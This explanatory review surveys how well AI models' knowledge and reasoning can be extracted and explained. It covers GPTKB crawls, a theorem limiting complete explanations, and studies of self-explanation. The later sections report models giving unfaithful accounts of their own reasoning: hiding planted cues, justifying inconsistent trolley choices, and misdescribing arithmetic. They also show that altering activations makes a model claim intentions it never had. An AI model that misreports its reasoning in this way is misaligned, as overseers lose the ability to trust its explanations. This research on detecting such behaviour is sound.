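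A confabulation is a fluent but false statement that gives no sign of being false. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested how readily three models confabulate by giving them the GPTKB prompt for 100 entities that do not exist, including the "Milan Flying Public Transport System". The correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

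A false triple can still be useful to someone inspecting the model. In one GPTKB Studio crawl, GPT-6-Luna generated a triple that placed the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top. If the model would give a user the same answer, the triple accurately records its mistake. Other false triples may exist only because the prompt pushed the model to produce facts, or because of an incorrect merge, such as when the program behind v1.5 treated "founder" and "founder of" as the same relation. A reader can't tell from the triple alone which of these caused the error.

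### Whether the crawl ends and whether runs agree

Hu and colleagues stopped the first two large crawls after ten rounds, so it was unclear whether a crawl would ever run out of new entities. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this on three smaller topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and Germany's DAX 40 stock index. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic in English, and all 30 crawls ended. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities on average.

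Changing the language or the model sometimes produced crawls that did not end. In Italian, German and French, the Babylon crawl was still running after 96 hours, largely because the model kept generating slightly different names for the same thing. The Italian crawl listed both "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Crawls of three of the five other models also did not finish. One of these models, Teuken, got stuck repeating a syllable, and each repetition created a new "entity", such as "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu". A crawl with no limit on its topic could run forever if it reached one subject like this.

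To compare two runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities found in both by the number found in either. If one run lists Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the other lists Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the runs share one of four names and score 0.25. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the stock index. For two runs of equal size, 0.33 means that about half of each run's entities appear in the other. The scores understate the agreement because they count "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as different entities. When names with nearly the same meaning were also accepted, 58% to 69% of entities had a match.

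The differences matter for anyone looking up a single subject. The number of triples about Hammurabi, Babylon's best-known king, ranged from 14 to 40 across the ten runs. The Celestial Bull, which is more obscure, had seven triples in two of the runs and none in the other eight. Giordano and Razniewski therefore recommend combining runs. In their final version they kept only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten, which removed many that had appeared by chance but also everything about the Celestial Bull.

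### What a missing triple means

GPTKB's builders describe their results as a lower bound on what a model knows, because the model may know facts that are missing from GPTKB.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for 500 subjects and compared the answers with facts drawn from Wikipedia and other websites. No model produced more than 35% of those facts. The models may never have learned some of the missing facts, but other results show that they also left out facts they knew. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 31% at high effort, although its parameters were the same. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort.

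A model may also hold back certain kinds of knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, at least twice as many as for any other type of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training taught it to avoid writing about people. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no private contact details in GPTKB v1.5, but they do not treat this as a guarantee of privacy. GPT-4.1 may not have such details, or it may have learned not to disclose them when prompted this way. For the same reason, a crawl could reveal that a model has dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, but could do little to show that the model lacks it.

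Omissions make the total number of triples too low, while duplicates and inventions make it too high, so the total is not a lower bound on what the model knows. The bound applies to individual facts, because a model that states an obscure fact correctly probably did not do so by chance.

### What triples leave out

A distance involves two places and a number, but a triple has room for only one object, so GPT-5.1 put one of the places in the relation and wrote "Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km". This is partly why GPTKB 2.0 has more than 200,000 relations. Conditions are even harder to fit into a triple than distances. "Doxycycline, instance of, antibiotic" works well, but the format is poorly suited to "avoid doxycycline in pregnancy unless the alternatives are worse".

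GPTKB mostly leaves out procedures and skills. For example, a complete list of GPT-5.1's statements about chess players would not show how well it plays chess. Hu and colleagues also deliberately restricted the crawl to named entities, because in early trials it drifted into translations and facts about words. They note that GPTKB does not capture a language model's linguistic and procedural knowledge.

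*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used a similar crawl to have models write encyclopedia articles, about a million of them by GPT-5-mini. An article can include conditions and explain how facts are connected, but it is harder to search and count than a set of triples. The articles are also hard to check. For subjects that had a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not contain enough information to judge the other 30.5%. Across three families of models, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three crawls, so an inspector cannot use one model's encyclopedia as a guide to what another model knows.

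GPTKB's triples also omit how firmly the model holds a fact, whereas NARS stores a confidence value with every statement. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) puts the same question to a model ten times and counts the correct answers, a measure that could fill this gap. A model that gets a drug's maximum dose right ten times out of ten is safer to rely on than one that gets it right six times, but either could produce the same correct triple in a single crawl. Repeating every question ten times would make a crawl about ten times as expensive.

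### Stated beliefs and behaviour

Hu and colleagues say that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base", because GPTKB contains false and contradictory statements. But "belief" may also be too strong a word. If a person believes that Anna is married to Ben, they also believe that Ben is married to Anna. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of marriages appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing direction in 100 of the one-way cases. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and gave a wrong answer in the rest. The entry "Anna, spouse, Ben" therefore shows what the model writes when prompted about Anna, but not that it could use the fact when asked about Ben.

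Similarly, GPT-4o-mini gave two lengths for the Elbe under different names, and the knowledge base doesn't show which one it would use to plan a boat trip. Giordano and Razniewski cite research suggesting that a model's factual knowledge can depend on the task, and that models can contain information their answers don't reveal. A later section covers attempts to read such information from a model's activations.

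*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper from the same project, argues for building large readable approximations of what models know, as a way to study a model without deciding in advance what to look for. GPTKB already does this for facts about named things. To justify the word "twin", researchers would also have to show that the statements predict what the model does. The accuracy checks compare triples with the web, so they do not test this. In the hospital example, a crawl might produce "amoxicillin, instance of, penicillin", but the doctor would still need to test whether the system avoids amoxicillin when a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy.

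## A proof that no short explanation of a capable model is complete

A longer crawl could fill some of the gaps in GPTKB, but no short text can cover everything a capable model does. In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang proved that four conditions cannot all be true at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is complete, and people can interpret that explanation.

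An explanation of a model is complete if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output. Interpretability is much harder to define, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. They assume that people can never interpret an extremely long text, though a short one can also be baffling. If no complete explanation is short, then on this assumption none is interpretable. They measure performance by perplexity and the complexity of the environment by Kolmogorov complexity.

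### Perplexity and Kolmogorov complexity

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the right answer. For a single answer, it is 1 divided by the probability that the system gave to that answer. If a system gives the right drug a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If it gives the right drug a probability of 1, its perplexity is 1, the best possible score. The theorem uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is called surprise and measured in bits. A perplexity of 8 is three bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and a perplexity of 1 is zero bits.

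The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it. The first million digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print them too. A million digits from a lottery machine almost certainly have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

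Changing the programming language alters the complexity of every text by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program that produces a text shows that the text is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex.

### The inequality and why it holds

The theorem concerns the shortest program that prints an answer *y* when given the question *x*. Suzuki and Wang write the length of that program as *C*(*y* | *x*) and prove that

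−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*.

*Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system assigns to the answer, so the first term is the surprise. The explanation *e* has |*e*| characters, each of which takes up to *L* bits, so *L*|*e*| is its length in bits. *L* is 7 for plain English characters. A larger character set could shorten the explanation on the page but would raise *L*. The constant *c* is the same for every system, question and answer. If we ignore *c* and the small logarithmic term, the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer.

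The proof makes the explanation part of a program. Suppose one hospital wants to send another the right answer to a question. It first sends a complete explanation of the AI system, which the receiving hospital uses to compute the probability of every possible answer. Say the probabilities are 1/2 for amoxicillin, 1/4 for doxycycline and 1/8 for each of two other drugs. The sender then needs only a short code to identify the right drug.

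To build the code, both hospitals divide the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per drug, with each stretch's length equal to the drug's probability. Amoxicillin gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and doxycycline the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75. In binary, every number in doxycycline's stretch starts with 0.10, so the digits "10" are enough to identify it. Those two bits match the surprise of an answer with a probability of 1/4. More probable answers get longer stretches, and so shorter codes. In the version that Suzuki and Wang use, the code is never more than about four bits longer than the surprise.

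The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that prints the right answer. By definition, no such program can be shorter than the answer's Kolmogorov complexity. The constant covers the fixed programs, and the logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

### A million answers

A million independent questions could each have a 20-bit answer that nobody can guess, like a random six-digit number. Together, the answers have a complexity of about 20 million bits. If a system answers all the questions perfectly, its surprise is zero, so a complete explanation of it must supply all 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The logarithmic term lowers this by only about 50 bits. At seven bits a character, the explanation would be about as long as 620,000 English words. Ordinary prose carries far less information per character,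 so a readable version would be much longer.

A worse system can have a shorter explanation. If it can answer half the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its surprise is 10 million bits and the explanation needs only the other 10 million. If it can answer none of them, saying that it guesses at random explains it completely.

The inequality barely limits how short an explanation of one short answer can be, because the constant could easily be larger than 20 bits, which would leave no minimum length. A complete explanation can be very short in this case anyway. If the system always answers a certain question with 483920, saying so completely explains how it responds to that question.

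Suzuki and Wang state their result for one input at a time. They add that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the explanation of any single response, give or take a constant. This requirement is weak when every response is short. The figure of 20 million bits comes from treating the million questions as one long input and the answers as one long output, which is valid because a complete explanation of the system determines all of its answers. The bound therefore matters for large batches of answers, or for a single answer that is very long and complex.

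The bound still applies when people look inside the system. Suzuki and Wang point out that the same inequality holds for an explanation that also accounts for the system's internal states, because those states can be counted as part of the output.

### Which environments are complex enough

A task can be difficult and still have low complexity in this sense. A short program could play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no computer could finish the search. Perfect chess moves therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, and the theorem allows a short, complete explanation of a perfect player, which is that it searches every continuation and picks the best move. That explanation would not help anyone understand a particular move. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure ignores running time and suggest including it in future work.

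Random variation doesn't force the explanation to be long either. The best possible forecast of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half. Its surprise is one bit per toss, which already matches the complexity of the results, so the explanation can be very short. The bound requires a long explanation only when the answers are complex but a good system can still predict them. The clearest case is an arbitrary fact, such as a telephone number, which looks random to anyone who doesn't already know it.

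The complexity must also affect the system's score. Suzuki and Wang construct an environment that follows a simple formula except for tiny changes in the probabilities of two outcomes, one of which takes a very long text to specify. An exact description of this environment must be long, but a system that follows the simple formula scores almost perfectly, and a short text explains that system completely.

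The claim that the environments of real language models are complex enough is a hypothesis. Suzuki and Wang support it by noting that nobody produced good general text by computer until models became very large. GPTKB offers some further support. If each of the 38.4 million triples in GPTKB 2.0 contained at least one bit that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduced and that nobody could work out from the other triples, a complete explanation of the model would need at least 4.8 megabytes. The explanation would also have to cover mistakes the model reliably makes, because the inequality holds for wrong answers too.

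Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of performance. A system that answers "use doxycycline" when the reference answer is "doxycycline" may score badly, even though a doctor would be equally satisfied with both. Some of the environment's complexity is therefore just wording, and a system could be useful without reproducing it.

### Explanations that are nearly complete

Suzuki and Wang deal only with complete explanations and leave partial ones to future work. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, had already studied the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the system. If it matched the system on every input, it would be the same function, and its shortest program would be as long as the system's. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on at least one input.

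Rao's result doesn't show whether the errors of a simpler explanation matter. It also allows for a very capable system that is itself simple, which a short explanation could describe completely. The newer theorem rules this out for complex environments, because it ties the length of the explanation to the answers the system gets right.

The inequality also limits explanations that are nearly complete, because it applies to the simplified system that a short explanation describes. In the example above, a one-million-bit explanation describes a system with at least about 19 million bits of surprise. At best, that is like knowing 50,000 of the million answers and guessing the others, so here an explanation a twentieth of the full length covers about a twentieth of the answers.

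### Long explanations that people can consult

An encyclopedia is far too long to memorize, but people use one easily. The complete explanation in the example could similarly be a table with the questions in alphabetical order, where a reader could find any answer in seconds.

Suzuki and Wang consider a related objection, that a long text can be interpretable if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem excludes. That reply does not apply to the encyclopedia, whose articles cannot be worked out from one another. People can still use it because each article makes sense on its own and they know where to find it. So the theorem shows that nobody can take in everything a system knows at once, which is a weaker conclusion than "uninterpretable" suggests. It does not show that people are unable to look up what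 the system knows.

However, not every complete explanation can be used like an encyclopedia. Suzuki and Wang note that the code and parameters of an openly released model already explain it completely, but a reader cannot look up "penicillin" in them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) offers a way to describe the difference. It splits the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe how its parts fit together and the length needed to interpret each part. The second length depends on how far the part's meaning is from ideas the reader already has, so it is short for a table of facts and very long for a list of parameters.

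A table also becomes less practical when answers depend on combinations of facts. Separate entries on penicillin allergy and pregnancy may not show what the hospital's system would recommend for a pregnant patient with the allergy. The table would need either an entry for every combination or rules for combining entries, which the reader would then have to apply.

### Explaining one decision

Most explanations cover a single decision and can be short. Rao proves that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole system and still be accurate in that region. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that breaks a network's parameters into components and identifies which ones mattered in each run, so a description of a particular run needs to include only those. According to the paper, however, a short description of the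 parameters involved does not guarantee a short description of the computation.

Even an explanation of one decision usually implies something about others. If the system reports that it avoided amoxicillin because of the patient's allergy, the doctor will expect it to do the same for other allergic patients. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) examines simple formulas that imitate a model on inputs similar to the one being explained. Such a formula can be accurate on average but wrong in the cases the user relies on it for. For example, if few of the similar records mention an allergy, a formula could be wrong about all the allergic patients and still have a low average error. In the paper's experiments, a low average error reliably indicated that the formula was also accurate in the cases that mattered, provided it met certain technical conditions.

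*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an explanation reduced to the fewest possible variables may leave out some that matter only on rare inputs. For example, a doctor could read accurate explanations of a thousand ordinary prescriptions written by an AI and still not learn how it would treat a patient with an unusual kidney disease.

### Earlier arguments by Yampolskiy and Charlesworth

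Yampolskiy (2019) had already argued, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, that some decisions of a superintelligent system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Explaining is a form of compression, because a useful explanation must be simpler than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions cannot have a shorter explanation.

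The counting argument is correct, but it proves only that some strings have no shorter form, not that any decision by an AI is one of them. Suzuki and Wang fill part of this gap by connecting an explanation's length to the complexity of the right answers.

Yampolskiy's example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and every parameter would not help the applicant, while naming only the top two facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But some of those facts may not affect the decision. If an applicant's debts are so large that the network would reject the application whatever the other 99 facts were, the debts fully explain the rejection, though not how the network would treat someone with smaller debts.

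Yampolskiy also argues that even if a system gave accurate explanations, people could not understand some of them. An explanation might be too long to take in, or it might require more intelligence than any person has. He supports this mostly by analogy, such as to the simplified answers adults give when young children ask where babies come from. The worry is reasonable, but he does not identify a decision that people could not understand with enough time and a good teacher.

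Another argument uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Yampolskiy matches decisions to statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve the meaning of the decision. Proving that a decision is right is also different from explaining how a system reached it. A chess program may choose a move that nobody can prove is best, but the record of the computation behind the move is still finite.

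*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) discusses a theorem about halting problems, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that some software tries to solve halting problems, and that an agent (a person, group or machine) can prove what the software's answers are and, for every program, whether the software gives a wrong answer. The theorem states that the agent can then find a halting problem that it can solve and the software cannot.

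The proof constructs a program that uses the software to predict whether the program itself will ever stop. The program runs forever if the software predicts that it will stop, and stops if the software predicts that it will run forever. If the software never answers, the program waits forever. The software therefore cannot give the right answer, but the agent can, because it can prove which of these three cases applies.

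So if an AI can solve every halting problem that people can, people cannot prove all of these facts about it. Unlike many arguments based on Gödel's work, the theorem does not assume that the agent never makes mistakes. But it requires proofs about the software's behaviour on infinitely many programs, and people fail the test if they cannot prove even one of the required facts. They could still understand nearly everything the AI does, or learn about it by experiment.

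Charlesworth presents the result mainly as a limit on how well an agent can understand itself by deduction. To reach the stronger conclusion that no agent can fully understand itself, Charlesworth needs the extra assumption that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it. This assumption is based on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and Charlesworth neither endorses nor rejects it. Even if it is true, a system could still give an accurate account of one of its decisions, because that doesn't require full understanding of itself.

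### Choosing what to explain

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on complete explanations in most cases. Where people can accept worse performance, they could use a simpler system that has a short, complete explanation. Otherwise, explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments and companies should plan for explanations always being incomplete.

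For the hospital, the important parts might include the maximum dose of each drug and the treatment of patients who are pregnant or have allergies. Such a list can be short because doctors already know these dangers, but it would miss any that nobody had thought of.

The same problem arises in the example of the million answers. Suppose exactly one of them is dangerous. It takes 20 bits to identify the question and another 20 to give the answer, so five bytes would be enough to warn people. But somebody who doesn't know which question to check may have to search all 2.5 megabytes to find the dangerous answer.

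## Claude's account of its own arithmetic: explanations given on request

The simplest way to get a short explanation of an AI system's answer is to ask the system for one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of the company's language model. After it correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95, they asked how it had reached that answer. It described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But the researchers had also traced the computation inside the network and found that it used a different method.

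### Two paths to 95

The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum by combining rough values, a number near 36 and a number near 60, into a total of about 92. The other worked out only the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and used a memorized entry, like a line in an addition table, to get a last digit of 5. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

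To find these paths, the researchers broke the network's activity down into "features", each of which responds to a particular pattern. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

The researchers also changed a feature to see whether the output would change. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in some text that contains no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Such traces leave out some of the network's mechanisms, but this experiment shows that the feature affects the last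 digit.

Other language models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add by a procedure similar to turning the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers.

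Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude described carrying because it learned to explain addition and to add in separate ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which people wrote. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters until it gave correct sums, and nothing forced its explanations to match the method it used.

The two accounts would predict different results if someone interfered with the network. Suppose researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "1 plus 3". If Claude used the carrying method, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 84. If it used two paths, the estimate of 92 would stay the same and the answer would be 94. But both accounts predict the correct answer on ordinary sums, so giving Claude more of them wouldn't show which account is false.

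### Hints and innocent explanations

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential demonstration of the problem. In this kind of test, researchers ask a question with and without a planted cue, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model chooses B only when the cue is present, the cue caused the answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models could follow such a cue and then justify the answer on other grounds without mentioning the cue. They studied reasoning written before the answer, which the next section covers.

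Models also fail when someone asks about the cue directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose the questions so that removing the hint would change about half of the answers, but without special training the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

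Newer models follow planted cues less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this makes the test less useful, because when a model ignores the cue, there is no influence for its explanation to mention or leave out. They found misleading explanations without planting any cue. In one question, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

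In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) worry about such explanations in policing. Analysts could vary the inputs to older risk-scoring systems and measure which ones changed the score. A language model can instead write a fluent justification for almost anything, and they call this "the appearance of explanation". They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence about its safety.

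An explanation can be coherent and still be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune software and explain why each change should help. The explanations were equally coherent in two tasks that differed in how much the models could observe of what caused the results. In the task where they could observe little, their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations proved right. In the task where they could observe much more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their changes succeeded.

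### Detecting an injected concept

These failures don't show that a model has no access to its own internal states. To test for such access, researchers need to know what is in the state the model is describing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by inserting known content into the model's internal state.

Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations while prompting it to talk about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, added those numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and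 remained coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections could have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise.

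In the other trials, the model usually missed the injection. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made it incoherent. Even the successful reports may be partly confabulated. When the model says that a thought feels "overly intense", researchers can check only whether it detected an injection and named the right concept.

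A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never reports one falsely, and researchers inject a concept in half of all trials. A "yes" then means that a concept was certainly injected, while a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it didn't belong. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. The result also shows that someone who can alter those activations can make the model claim an intention it never had.

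Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just having an impulse to say "dust". The experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

The wording of the question matters here, as it does when people ask a model about facts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when a model was simply asked about an injection, a real one raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included an explanation of how a model might access its earlier internal states, that probability reached 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

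Tests that don't interfere with the network have given less encouraging results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a study in which models had to predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. They predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, in which a model's stated judgments about sentences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

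### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A doctor is more likely to want to know how much each factor counted than whether someone has injected a concept. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied the first question in *Self-Interpretability*, using preferences they had given to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example between flats for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. Each option had five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose ceiling height has a weight of 60, floor area has a weight of −40, and the other attributes are equal. A flat that rates 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area scores 54 − 32 = 22, while one that rates 0.4 and 0.5 scores 24 − 20 = 4. Macbeth takes the first flat, although it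 is larger and he prefers small ones. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models choose between new options, and calculated from these choices how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights without stating a choice, so the models couldn't infer them from their own decisions.

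The correlation between the reported weights and the actual ones was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The same models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

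This second round of training also helped with new characters, for whom the models relied on their ordinary expectations, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is weaker evidence that the models have special access to themselves, because another model might predict the same ordinary expectations. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. The training that gave them the preferences may also have taught them to report those preferences correctly.

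A correlation of 0.75 means that the reported weights account for about 56% of the variation in the actual ones, so a report about a single attribute can still be badly wrong.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li and colleagues tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how the original would respond to various changes, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same task.

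In one task, the original model completes "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what. The copy of Qwen was completely right 64.0% of the time, Llama 54.1%, and Qwen without the training only 5%. In the task with hints, the copy correctly predicted what would happen without the hint in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

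The large difference in the second task may arise because the explaining model must predict what the original would answer without the hint, and a copy of the original can do this by answering the question itself. This is useful for predicting what the original would do, but it doesn't explain why the original would do it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a wider range of behaviour, most of it from real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B stated that a short piece of code for generating random numbers would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An investigating AI system tested whether the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

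Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given change would alter their own behaviour. The models improved, even on planted hints, which the training did not include, but they did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed change. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign of special access in this experiment.

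They also trained models to write explanations in their own words, which worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

The results may differ because Li and colleagues asked for details of the network's response that only a similar network could easily reproduce. An outsider has a better chance of guessing that a misleading name caused a mistake. Whatever the reason, a model can learn to describe itself more accurately and still have no advantage over a well-informed observer.

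### Human experts

People also make up reasons after the fact. Plunkett and colleagues cite some studies in which people accurately reported the weights behind their choices and others, such as Nisbett and Wilson's well-known 1977 study, in which they did not. The highest correlation the researchers know of between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, close to the 0.75 that their models reached after training. These figures come from choices between options with several attributes, and don't show how accurately a surgeon or a judge can explain a difficult professional decision.

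Institutions still rely on experts' reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American courts review decisions by expert agencies that judges may not fully understand. The law requires an agency to keep a record and give reasons, and courts often check whether the decision is plausible rather than correct. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." So an expert's reasons can have value even when nobody can see how the expert reached a decision. But people can also judge an expert by qualifications and past results, and a new AI model may have no comparable record.

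Researchers can experiment on an AI system far more freely than on a person. They can ask a model the same question 30 times from the same starting point, whereas a doctor who saw the same patient 30 times would remember the earlier visits. Researchers can then change one word and repeat the test. They can also record every activation and alter some of them, as they did in the arithmetic case, which is impossible with a living brain. Caputo suggests that such methods may eventually allow courts to verify an agency's reasoning in ways they cannot with human officials, but presents this as speculative.

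Tracing even a two-digit sum required specialists, though. Testing a model on changed inputs is much cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at one or two dollars.

### When a justification counts as evidence

If an explanation is right about why a model gave an answer, it should help people predict what the model will do when the question changes. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. In one pair, for example, two patients might differ only in age. Another model saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the benefit as

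(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% corrects 10 of every 30 mistakes, a benefit of 33%. The benefit ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants make such predictions, though the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

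An explanation could pass this test without containing anything that only the model could provide. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the benefit was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In every family, the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

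A correct answer is no evidence that Claude adds by carrying the one, as it says it does. If Claude carries, it should answer 94 to 36 plus 58, and it probably will, but any outsider who can add would make the same prediction without Claude's explanation.

Another test is to have the model name a change to the input that would reverse its answer, and then check whether that change does reverse it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this method and also measures how small the change is. The size matters because a model could reverse almost any answer by rewriting the whole question, which would reveal little about the original decision.

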